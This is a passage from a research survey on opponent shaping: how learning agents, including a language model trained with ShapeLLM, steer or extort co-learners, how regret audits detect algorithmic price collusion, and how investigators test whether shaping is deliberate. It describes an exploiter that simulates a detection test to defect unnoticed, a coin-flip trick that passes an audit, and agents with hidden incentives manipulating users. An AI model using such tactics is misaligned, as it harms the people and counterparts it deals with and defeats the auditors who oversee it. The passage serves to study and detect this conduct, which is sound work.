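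An example with two sellers shows why ordinary regret is not enough. Their costs are 0.1 and 0.2 per unit, and what buyers would pay for each product ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose the second seller instead holds its price at 0.66, and the first can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. The first seller offers those buyers 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned it more, so it passes the ordinary regret check. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it fails the swap regret check.

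In that example the first seller has private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that the ordinary check can fail even when neither seller has any. In their example, one seller steers a mean-based rival into charging high prices for a constant fraction of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, at the buyers' expense, and the ordinary regret of both vanishes.

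A learner without swap regret can still follow another seller to high prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang argue that the leading seller then has swap regret, since it could have earned more by responding to its rival's prices. An auditor should therefore test both sellers.

#### Filling in the missing sales

A seller's records contain what it sold at the price it posted but not what it would have sold at other prices. The auditor can estimate the missing figures if the algorithm chose its prices at random with known probabilities. Suppose the algorithm posted a price with probability 0.05 and sold 0.4 units. The auditor enters 0.4/0.05 = 8 for that price in that round, and 0 in rounds when another price came up. Since 8 comes up 5% of the time, the entries average 0.4, which matches the sales at that price.

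The 2024 version required every price to have some chance of appearing in every round. Sellers whose algorithms didn't meet this requirement could add a little random pricing, slightly reducing their profit. The 2025 version drops the requirement and fills gaps in the data with the assumption least favorable to the seller that the data allow. Demand never rises with price, so for a price the seller had no chance of posting, the auditor uses the estimated demand at the next lower price the seller might have posted. If there was no such price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought.

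The audit needs a great deal of data. To tell a regret of at most r from one of at least 2r, with a probability of error of at most α, it is enough to have

T ≥ 2·ln(2k²/α)·(k·p/r)²·(1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, p the highest price and π the smallest probability with which the seller posted any price it might have used. With ten prices up to 1, a smallest probability of 0.01, r = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, because this is a worst-case guarantee, but Hartline and colleagues themselves recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

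#### What a pass certifies

The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's costs, so a seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost in a plausible range. A pass therefore means that the prices would be competitive at some plausible cost. The seller may still have acted as if its costs were higher than they are, or ignored information that would have led it to charge less.

A simulation in the 2025 paper shows how much the range of costs the auditor considers possible matters. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of each price's value. In 100 runs of a million rounds each, they usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, when competitive prices would have been 0.50 and 0.55. The audit estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 per round using its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 using an assumed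 cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor knows its cost and passes if the auditor considers 0.3 possible.

Neither seller in this simulation was designed to shape the other. Both ran the same simple algorithm, which estimates the value of each price as if the market were stationary. An audit with accurate costs would correctly find that the prices were too high, but it would be wrong to take that result as evidence of a shaper.

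Sellers that optimise badly also fail. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are available and a regulator can reasonably require sellers to use them. They also count any outcome as collusive if a seller gives up an immediate gain because it anticipates how others will respond, so the two cooperating prisoners would fail. This makes sense for a rule meant to keep prices low, because the regulator doesn't have to find out why a seller failed, whereas an investigator looking for a shaper has to know the reason.

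The audit also tests a single run, not the algorithm that produced it. The 2025 paper describes a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive algorithm, the seller passes the audit, even if the auditor knows about the coin.

### Tests during play

Players can also test each other during the game. If they agree in advance how each will learn, a test only has to detect departures from the agreement, and nobody needs to know V.

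In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton and Riché built agents of this kind and called their method learning tit-for-tat. The agents agree to learn the policy that maximises the sum of both players' rewards. Each agent sees its counterpart's moves but not the probabilities behind them, so it fits two models to those moves. The restricted model assumes the counterpart follows the agreed learning rule and estimates only how much it experiments at the start. The flexible model is a neural network that predicts the moves without assuming the counterpart is cooperating. If the counterpart is keeping to the agreement, the restricted model should predict its moves about as well as the flexible one.

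At the end of each 20-round episode, the agent resamples the recorded moves many times to allow for chance. For each resample, it measures how much better or worse the restricted model predicts the moves. It then takes a chosen quantile q of these differences and averages it with the values from earlier episodes. If the average is negative, the agent concludes that its counterpart has defected and spends the next episode trying to minimise the counterpart's reward.

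A lower q catches more departures but also produces more false accusations. Ignoring the averaging over episodes, at q = 0.95 about 95% of the resamples must favour the flexible model before the agent punishes anyone, while at q = 0.55 about 55% are enough.

Clifton and Riché then built an exploiter that simulates the test and acts selfishly whenever it expects to escape detection. The table lists average payoffs per round over 4,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the testing agent's payoff first. Mutual cooperation gives each agent −1, and mutual defection gives each −2.

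| Testing agent's q | Against an agent using the same test and q | Against an exploiter that assumes q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| 0.95 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

Against the lenient test, the exploiter earned 0.13 more than an honest partner would have. That gain is uncertain because the standard errors are as large as 0.1, but the testing agent's loss of 0.30 is clearer. An agent using the strict test punished the same exploiter heavily, but two honest agents using that test did worse than two using the lenient one. When Clifton and Riché treated the choice of agent as a game, in equilibrium the tester used q = 0.95 with probability 0.88 and q = 0.55 otherwise. In longer games the exploiter stopped profiting, and every pairing they tried ended within 0.03 points of full cooperation, apparently because the exploiter came to expect punishment.

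The test detects departures from the agreed rule, whatever their purpose, so the agents also punished a naive learner that pursued only its own reward. Doing so considerably reduced their own rewards. An honest partner can also fail the test if the restricted model is slightly wrong. For example, in a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, several routes to a coin may be equally short. Tiny errors in the estimated value of each route could then make an innocent choice look very unlikely under the agreed rule. Clifton and Riché therefore treated routes of nearly equal value as equal.

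Collina and colleagues describe a test with proven error rates in an appendix to their work on groups of learners facing one agent. Their protocol protects the group only if every learner follows it, so each learner checks the others. It uses the agent's past moves to simulate what the other learners should be doing, and from this it predicts how much it would gain from each possible swap of its own actions. It also estimates the actual gain from the payoffs it receives, with the same weighting by probability that the pricing audit uses. The learner keeps a running total of the difference between the estimated and predicted gains. After s rounds, it raises a flag if the total for any swap is larger in size than

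h(s) = M·√(2sΛ)

M is the largest error a single round can contribute, and Λ grows with the logarithm of the length of the game. The square root appears because random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows more slowly than the number of rounds, while the sum of a steady departure grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A learner that raises a flag switches permanently to an algorithm that keeps its own swap regret low whatever the others do.

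In a game of a million rounds, the chance that any learner raises a false alarm is below one in a trillion. The tradeoff is low sensitivity. With two learners, two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the threshold at the end of such a game is still about 0.62 per round, and the proof guarantees detection only of departures at least twice that size. A fellow learner could therefore deviate substantially for a million rounds and might still go undetected.

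The test can't detect the shaper because the learner computes the predicted gains from the agent's actual moves. A change in the agent's play therefore alters both the prediction and the estimate, and the difference between them stays the same on average.

In another part of the appendix, the learners do watch the agent. The agent can commit to one of a list of mixed actions by how often it plays a particular action in the opening rounds. The learners then give the agreed response while its later moves stay close to that mixture. To check this, they add up the differences between how many times the agent has played each action and how many times the mixture implies, and they stop giving the agreed response once the sum exceeds about T^(2/3). In a game of 1,000 rounds, the limit is 100. If the agent had committed to Top and switched to Bottom after round 500, every round of Bottom would add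 2 to the sum, and the learners would notice at round 551. Exceeding the limit shows that the agent stopped playing a fixed mixture, but not why, since an advertiser that had run out of money would exceed it too.

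## Comparison with an ordinary learner in reinforcement-learning experiments

When both agents are programs, an investigator can rerun the interaction with a different agent in place of the suspected shaper. The replacement is usually a naive learner trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes an action more likely if it has led to high rewards. Researchers who build shaping algorithms make the same comparison to show that their algorithms work, and most of the evidence comes from their experiments.

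An ordinary learner also influences its co-learner. For example, two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma lead each other to defect. The comparison therefore shows how the suspected agent's influence differs from an ordinary learner's, and the agent may still have influenced its co-learner even if the difference is zero.

### How shaping algorithms work

Foerster and colleagues introduced the first opponent-shaping algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) set out its objective in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to increase J₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected total reward given the other player's current parameters θ₂. LOLA instead increases

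J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step a naive learner would take next to increase its own reward. That step depends on θ₁, because what pays for the learner depends on how the agent plays. LOLA differentiates through the step, which means that it counts the effect of θ₁ on the learner's next update when it decides how to change θ₁.

The Stag Hunt shows what difference this makes. Two players each hunt stag or hare. A player who hunts stag earns 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. A player who hunts hare earns 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 otherwise. Suppose the agent hunts stag with probability p and the learner with probability q. The learner's expected payoff has slope 2p − 1 in q, so the learner moves towards stag only if p is above 1/2. The agent's expected payoff has slope 2q − 1 in p. If both probabilities start at 0.4, both slopes are −0.2, and two naive learners drift towards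 hare.

A LOLA agent that assumes a step size of 0.1 predicts that the learner will move to q′ = 0.4 + 0.1 × (2p − 1), which is 0.38 when p is 0.4. The agent's expected payoff is then 2pq′ + 2q′ − p + 1, and its slope in p is

(2q′ − 1) + 0.2 × (2p + 2) = −0.24 + 0.56 = 0.32

The −0.24 is the immediate loss from hunting stag more often, and the 0.56 is the gain from making the learner's next step more favourable. The sum is positive, so the agent moves towards stag, and once p passes 1/2 the learner does too.

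Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) note in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that researchers had shown LOLA to work only with full access to the learner's parameters, or to its gradients and their derivatives. LOLA performed significantly worse when it had to estimate the policy from the learner's behaviour. It also plans only one step ahead, so it misses ways of influencing the learner that take longer to have an effect.

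Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues published in 2022, avoided these problems by having the agent collect its reward over a longer period. A trial consists of several episodes, and the learner updates after each one. M-FOS adjusts the agent only after the whole trial, so the learner's entire training becomes one long episode for the agent. If an early move teaches the learner something useful to the agent, the agent gets more reward later in the trial, and reinforcement learning makes that move more likely in the next trial.

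M-FOS used one network to play and another to adjust the first network's policy between episodes. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) combined both roles in a single network with a memory, called Shaper. They distinguish history, the events of the current episode, from context, the events of earlier episodes in the trial. An agent can use history to reward or punish a recent move, as tit-for-tat does, and context to see how the learner has been changing. Shaper keeps its memory across episodes and erases it only after the trial.

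An agent trained this way needs many trials, each with a learner that starts from scratch. Zhou and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect access to such learners when the agent's and the learner's interests partly conflict.

Duque and colleagues did without both the predicted update and the long trial. Their algorithm, Advantage Alignment, assumes that the learner favours actions from which it expects more reward, so an agent can influence the learner by changing which actions pay. The advantage of an action is the difference between its expected reward and the player's average in the same situation. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely in proportion to its own advantage A₁(t) in round t. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

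A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · S(t) · A₂(t)

where A₂(t) is the learner's advantage, β sets the strength of the shaping and γ discounts rewards over time. S(t) is the sum of γ^(t−k) · A₁(k) over all earlier rounds k, so it is positive if recent play has gone well for the agent.

If β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and the agent had an advantage of 2 in the previous round and 0 in every earlier round, S(t) is 1.8. If the agent now takes an action with an advantage of 1 for itself and −1 for the learner, A* is 1 − 0.9 × 1.8 = −0.62. Training makes the action less likely even though it benefits the agent. If the agent's advantage in the previous round had been −2, A* would be 2.62 and training would make the same action much more likely. The agent therefore learns to return favours and to retaliate, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma the trained agents behaved much like tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also prove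 that LOLA's update has a similar form under an assumption about how the players' policies depend on their parameters.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applied Advantage Alignment to language models, with the aim of training them to cooperate without being easy to exploit. In its experiments, the trained agents played against other fixed policies, with their own policies also fixed. That tests how well a trained policy performs but not whether it changes a learner.

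Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much the other player has helped or harmed it, minus how much it has helped or harmed the other player. In each round it earns a bonus equal to that balance multiplied by the effect of its own action on the other player's expected reward. According to Zhou and colleagues, this is enough to steer purely self-interested learners towards cooperation. The Reciprocator does not predict the learner's next update or sum reward over many episodes, so an investigator would not find either calculation in its code.

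### The experiments with ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a shaper on the prisoner's dilemma using ShapeLLM, their adaptation of M-FOS to language models. The underlying model was gemma-2-2b-it. In every round, each player read a description of the game and answered with a single token naming its move. The naive learner's prompt also contained the previous round's moves. The shaper's prompt contained those moves and a count of how often each combination of moves had occurred so far in the trial. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, and the researchers ran five copies of each trial in parallel. They trained both players with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

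The experiments used five games. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the shaper wins a point from the learner if the coins match and loses one if they don't. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 2 if both swerve and loses 5 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a cooperative version of this game, the shaper gets 6 instead of 3 when both cooperate. The Stag Hunt had the payoffs given above.

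After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table lists average payoffs per round, and the third column gives the shaper's payoff first. The averages cover five random seeds, or ten for the baselines in Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the cooperative prisoner's dilemma. The last column gives V, the shaper's Stackelberg value.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper and naive learner | V |
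|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 | 4 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 | 1 |

The shaper did better than a naive learner in every game. Its co-learner did worse with the shaper than with a naive learner in the first three games, but better in the last two.

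The outcomes the players reached during training are more informative than the final payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated often at first. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while, and reduced it again until the shaper was exploiting the learner almost completely. When the learner started out less willing to cooperate, the shaper cooperated for longer before exploiting it. If the shaper had only been learning to beat a fixed opponent, it would have had no reason to keep cooperating, because defection gives a higher payoff in every round.

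Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the letters that stood for the moves, which produced learners that initially chose the first move (cooperate, heads or swerve) about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Against these learners, the shaper earned 3.95 to 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.96 to 0.99 in Matching Pennies and 2.95 to 3.00 in Chicken. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50, still well above the baseline. When the prompt listed the moves in reverse order, both players began by choosing the first move almost every time. In some runs of the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, they never tried the other move until the researchers added a reward for exploration. Even then, one of the five Chicken runs ended with both players swerving.

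The shaper's learning rate and other training settings were tuned separately for each experiment, while the naive learners mostly kept one set. Some of the difference from the baseline may therefore come from tuning. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary learner in the shaper's place the same tuning.

### What else could explain a higher reward

Chicken has two stable outcomes, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Each baseline run ended in one of them, and the average of 2.00 means that each player won half the runs. An ordinary learner therefore earns about 3 in half of its runs. A single run in which the agent earns 3 is hardly evidence of shaping.

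Repeating the run with new seeds helps only if the players' starting tendencies don't favour one outcome. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested a naive learner with extra information in Chicken, and it won four runs out of five, earning 2.60 on average. When they changed the letters for the other player's moves, it lost every run and earned 1.00, so the starting tendencies had decided the outcome rather than the extra information. A shaper facing a learner with the new letters earned 2.99, so training with ShapeLLM did change which outcome the pair reached.

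In the Stag Hunt, nine of the ten baseline runs ended with both players hunting hare, and all five runs with a shaper ended with both hunting stag. If each run had a one-in-ten chance of ending with both hunting stag, all five would do so once in 100,000 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. But an agent that always hunted stag would also make stag the learner's best response. It would earn 4, and an agent that always went straight in Chicken would earn 3 once the learner learned to swerve. The shaper's payoffs in these two games are slightly below V. They show that it influenced the learner, but not that it did anything a constant action couldn't have done.

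In the cooperative prisoner's dilemma the shaper earned far more than V, but tit-for-tat could have led to the same mutual cooperation with a learner that sees the previous round. The result in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is harder to explain this way because, as Garcia Segura and colleagues point out, the shaper's 3.96 points per round is more than tit-for-tat or extortion could earn. An extortionate strategy, in the sense of Press and Dyson, rewards cooperation just enough to make it the other player's best response and keeps the larger share for itself. The other player can always secure 1 point per round by defecting, and if it earns 1, the agent can earn at most 3⅔. At least 0.29 of the shaper's points per round therefore came from the learner earning less than it could have by defecting.

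A lack of exploration may explain this failure. One of the exploited learners earned 0.01 per round, so it can have defected in at most about one round in a hundred. It updated on batches of 100 rounds, so each batch would contain about one defection to learn from. The shaper may have first taught the learner to cooperate almost every time, then exploited a nearly fixed opponent. That would still be shaping, but it would have happened earlier in training, and the final payoff would mostly measure how well the shaper played against an opponent that hardly changed.

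The 100 games played after training are inconclusive because Garcia Segura and colleagues don't say whether the learner continued to update during them. The shaper earned about as much in games of 50 and 100 rounds as in games of 20.

### Controls that separate the explanations

An investigator can test these explanations by changing one part of the experiment at a time.

| Change | What it tests | Who made it |
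|---|---|---|
| Stop the learner's updates | Whether the agent would earn as much from a party that does not learn | Khan and colleagues, after two episodes |
| Put the best fixed policy in the agent's place | Whether the agent gains by adapting to the learner | Khan and colleagues, approximately |
| Erase the agent's memory between episodes | Whether the agent has to follow the learner's progress | Khan and colleagues |
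| Put a fully trained naive learner in the agent's place | Whether practice at the game is enough | Khan and colleagues |
| Bring in learners the agent has not met | Whether the agent has only adapted to one particular learner | Khan and colleagues |
| Give a naive learner more information | Whether information alone produces the effect | Garcia Segura and colleagues |

Garcia Segura and colleagues don't report a run with a frozen learner or one with the best fixed policy. They trained a new shaper for each learner they tested, so these tests don't measure how a shaper performs with an unfamiliar learner.

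#### A frozen learner

Suppose a learner cooperates 75% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with ShapeLLM's payoffs, and an investigator freezes its policy. An agent that always defects earns 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25 per round against it. Two naive learners earn 1 each, so a comparison with them would show a gain of 2.25, even though the agent taught the learner nothing. To isolate the part of the gain that depends on the learner's updates, the investigator trains the agent once against a frozen learner and once against an updating one, then compares the agent's payoffs.

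Khan and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. Their prisoner's dilemma gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator −3. Shaper earned −0.1 per round against a learner that updated throughout, but −0.8 when the learner stopped updating after two episodes. This suggests that much of Shaper's usual payoff came from the learner's later updates. Shaper also adjusted to the change by defecting against frozen learners whether they cooperated or defected, which is the best response in both cases. A version without context earned only −1.25.

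The −0.8 is still well above the −2 of mutual defection, but the gap has more than one source. Shaper had two episodes to teach the learner before it stopped updating. Freezing the learner before the first episode would show how much Shaper could earn without teaching it.

#### A fixed policy against the same learner

The closest approximation to a best fixed policy in these experiments is Good Shepherd, an earlier algorithm that Balaguer and colleagues published in 2022. Like M-FOS, it is trained over whole trials, but its agent sees only the previous round and therefore follows the same rule throughout a trial. Its payoff is an estimate of V₁, in the notation used earlier for policies with limited memory. The estimate may be too low, because training may not have found the best such rule.

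Khan and colleagues played each finished agent against 20 new naive learners. The table lists average payoffs per round, with the agent's first.

| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching Pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper gained 1.9 points over the naive learner, and a rule that used only the previous round gained 1.0 of those points. In Matching Pennies, such a rule gained nothing because the learner could adapt to any fixed pattern. Shaper's entire 0.9-point gain there depended on a longer memory.

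The proportion was different again in a larger game. Players walk around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, then play a prisoner's dilemma in which their moves depend on the coins they hold. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each per episode, while Good Shepherd, which uses a fixed policy, earned 16.16 and Shaper earned 22.44. The fixed policy therefore accounts for more than 60% of Shaper's gain over a naive learner. Shaper's co-learner earned 21.49, nearly four times what it would have earned with another naive learner.

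Early in each trial, Shaper picked up nearly all the coins, especially the "defect" coins, so its co-learner found mostly "cooperate" coins. The co-learner received some reward from playing with these and became more cooperative in later episodes. Shaper therefore taught it partly by limiting what it could try.

#### Memory and skill

Khan and colleagues tested the role of context by erasing Shaper's memory between episodes of Matching Pennies. Shaper's payoff fell from 0.5 to 0 when episodes lasted two rounds, but stayed at 0.5 when they lasted 100 rounds.

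Khan and colleagues conclude that the history of a single long episode can reveal how the learner is learning. But a simpler explanation is that 100 rounds are enough for an agent to work out the learner's current policy and play against it, without knowing how that policy came about or how it will change. The payoffs would be the same under either explanation. To distinguish them, an investigator could repeat the experiment with the agent's memory erased and the learner frozen. If the agent still earned 0.5, it would not need to know about the learner's past or how it would change to earn that payoff.

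An experienced agent may also prevent its co-learner from learning. In the Coin Game, two players on a small grid collect coins of two colours, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Khan and colleagues found that an agent that had played many times could pick up every coin before a beginner reached one, leaving the beginner with no rewards to learn from. The researchers dealt with this by checking that beginners still learned beside a fully trained naive learner, and by changing what players could see so that beginners learned more easily. In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, a fully trained naive learner earned 6.33 against a beginner, far less than Shaper's 22.44, so practice at the game explains little of Shaper's gain.

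The Coin Game was also a poor test of memory. Good Shepherd, which remembers almost nothing, earned 5.44 in it, while Shaper earned 4.63. The positions on the grid often show what the players have just done. For example, if both players and a new coin are on the same square, the players probably raced for the previous coin, and one of them was trying to take a coin of the other's colour. An agent can therefore punish a past action by responding to the positions, without remembering the action.

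#### Unfamiliar learners

The 20 new learners in the matrix games started from random parameters, and Shaper's parameters were fixed when it met them. Its payoffs therefore show that it could shape learners it had not trained with. But all 20 were naive learners trained with PPO. When Khan and colleagues paired trained shapers with each other in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned only 7.32 against M-FOS. Neither agent updated its parameters in these games, though both could adapt through memory. A shaper that fails with one kind of co-player may still succeed with another, so a negative result is weak evidence against shaping unless the test learner resembles the one the investigator is worried about.

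### Matching Pennies and the constant-sum theorem

Deng and colleagues proved that in a constant-sum game, an agent can't average more than the game's value, V, in the long run against a no-regret learner. In Matching Pennies, a constant-sum game with V = 0, the shaping agent nevertheless earned 0.99 per round in ShapeLLM and 0.9 in Shaper. These results are compatible with the proof because the learners in these experiments had high regret.

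The learners' payoffs alone are enough to put a lower bound on their regret. Whatever sequence of coins the agent shows, the learner's total payoff from always playing heads would be the negative of its total from always playing tails, so the better of the two is at least zero. A learner that lost 0.99 per round therefore had a regret of at least 0.99 per round, and the learner that lost 0.9 had a regret of at least 0.9.

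The outcomes in the ShapeLLM experiment suggest how this happened. Both players chose heads as often as both chose tails, so the learner did not simply favour one side. A learner that switched sides every round would produce these counts if the shaper switched with it. If the learner had always played heads, it would have broken even against the same sequence of shaper moves. No agent could have predicted its next move if it had chosen sides at random.

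PPO adjusts a policy to earn more against the kind of play it has recently seen. That alone doesn't guarantee low regret against an agent that keeps changing, and Garcia Segura and colleagues don't claim that their learner has low regret. For Matching Pennies, they also cut its learning rate to a tenth of the usual value because two naive learners at the usual rate settled on predictable moves. The slower learning may have given the shaper more time to exploit each policy. Assos and colleagues proved a bound for a different algorithm that allows ten times the total excess when the learning rate is a tenth as large.

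The theorem also concerns long games, whereas Khan and colleagues began every trial with a new learner. Even a learner whose regret eventually vanishes can lose heavily at first, and an agent that meets a new learner in each trial can make that early gain every time. An excess over V in Matching Pennies is therefore strong evidence that the learner was exploitable, but it doesn't show that the agent could keep exploiting a learner with a no-regret guarantee over a long game.

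### Learners that adapt within their context

A language model can change its behaviour during a conversation while its parameters stay the same, because each response depends on the text so far. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent can shape such a learner.

The experiments used small recurrent networks instead of language models, and a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator scored −1. An agent first trained against many random opponents, each of which chose its moves with fixed probabilities that depended only on the previous round. The agent wasn't told which opponent it faced, so it learned to work this out during the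 game and switch to the best response.

They then froze its parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent, using its tendency to adapt to the other player's moves to get it to cooperate on unfair terms. The new agent earned about 0.9 per round when trained with an algorithm that simulates the next 15 rounds before each move, and about 1.25 with a standard algorithm, Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C). V in this game is 0. A player who always defects earns at least 0, and the most an agent can earn without pushing the other player below 0 is 1.5. Both payoffs are below this limit, unlike the shaper's 3.96 in the ShapeLLM experiment, so they could come from extorting a learner that responds sensibly.

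Freezing the parameters is therefore not enough to stop such a learner from learning. An investigator also has to control the record it sees, for instance by showing it the same transcript before each test move. The naive learners in the ShapeLLM experiment saw only the previous round, so they could learn little in context, and freezing their parameters would have stopped nearly all of their learning.

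Weis and colleagues also found that the baseline depends on how the ordinary learners were trained. Two agents trained only against each other ended in mutual defection, the usual result for naive learners. When each played half its training games against the other and half against random opponents, they learned to cooperate, whether they used A2C or the algorithm that simulates future rounds. If they were told at the start which opponent they faced, they defected. According to Weis and colleagues, cooperation arises because each agent adapts during the game, which makes it open to extortion, and each then tries to extort the other. Early in training, both agents did try to extort each other at the start of a game, then cooperated more as it went on.

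A2C is an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that treats the other player as part of the environment, yet here it produced agents that shape each other. An investigator who used one of these agents as the naive baseline could miss a shaper that behaves the same way. The investigator should therefore use a baseline agent whose memory is too short to follow the learner's changes, or first check how the agent behaves towards a learner that adapts in context.

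## When shaping counts as deliberate and how to test for it

Researchers wanted Shaper and the ShapeLLM agent to shape their co-learners and chose training methods that rewarded shaping. An investigator studying an unfamiliar agent may not know what its makers wanted or how they trained it. Shaping a learner "on purpose" can also mean several things.

### Three senses of "deliberate"

Shaping can be deliberate in three senses, each of which can occur without the other two. It is planned if the agent expects its actions to change the learner and chooses them for that reason. It is trained-in if training made the behaviour more likely because the change in the learner raised the agent's reward. It is designed if someone who built or deployed the agent wanted the learner to change.

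*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) quotes a listener who hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands. The listener planned to change what the recommender would learn. Nobody had designed the listener to do this, and the plan required only a belief about how recommenders work, not past rewards for false thumbs-ups.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender that its makers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score higher by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. If the training process keeps the highest-scoring versions, it may favour versions that change their users. That shaping would be trained-in, but it would not be designed, because the makers wanted only good predictions, or planned, because no version has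 any expectations about the users' future.

Shaping can be only designed, as when a person who knows the game with Top and Bottom writes a script that plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. The script exploits any mean-based learner it plays against, but it has no expectations and was not trained.

Shaping is often deliberate in more than one sense. The ShapeLLM agent's shaping, for example, was both trained-in and designed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden incentives changed users' beliefs, at least briefly, while giving everyday advice. That influence was designed, because the researchers had set up the agents to manipulate users, but we can't tell from the users' changed beliefs whether the models also planned it.

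Some influence fits none of the three senses. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that language models can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet, even if nobody wanted them to and no reward depended on changing anyone. Other cases are borderline. For example, a company may train a recommender to maximise viewing time, suspect that this will alter people's tastes and not care. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite Baron's argument that a human manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. The company would meet that condition even if it didn't want to change anyone's tastes.

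The choice between senses of "deliberate" has legal consequences. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) connects intent with the word "purposefully" in the Act's ban on manipulative techniques, and explains that a system can have intent without reasoning or planning as a human does. A regulator who required planning would need evidence of what the system expected. One who accepted shaping learned in training would examine the training, and one who looked for evidence that the designer wanted the shaping would start with the company's documents.

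### From a definition to a test

Carroll, Chan and colleagues review two formal definitions of intent. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better. This covers almost everything a competent agent does, and doesn't identify which of an action's effects the agent was trying to cause.

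Under Ashton's definition, which draws on criminal law, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The listener who gave the false thumbs-up meets all four conditions. But so does a player who defects for the higher immediate reward and foresees that the defection will also teach the other player something useful, even though this player would have defected without that side effect.

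To rule out side effects of this kind, an investigator has to show that the expected change in the learner affected what the agent did. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest a test based on work by Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If a system adapts so as to keep or increase its influence on a person, planning is a plausible explanation. An investigator can look for such adaptation without reading the system's expectations from its internals, which is difficult with language models and many trained agents.

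### Switching the learning on and off

For shaping, the relevant effect of an action is its effect on what the other party learns. Write the value that a planning agent puts on action a as

value(a) = u(a) + L(a)

where u(a) is what the agent expects to earn immediately and L(a) is what it expects to earn later because a changes the learner. If the other party can't learn, L(a) is zero for every action. The investigator therefore keeps the immediate payoffs the same, switches the learning on or off, and measures

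D = P(a | learning on) − P(a | learning off)

where P(a | …) is the probability that the agent chooses a in that condition.

In the prisoner's dilemma with ShapeLLM's payoffs, cooperating earns the agent 1 point less per round than defecting, whichever move the learner makes. Suppose an agent cooperates with a party that learns and defects against an otherwise identical party that doesn't. By giving up that point when the other party can learn, the agent acts as if its effect on the learner is worth at least 1 point per round. This test compares the agent's actions toward the two parties, whereas the earlier comparison with a frozen learner measured how much of the agent's payoff depended on learning.

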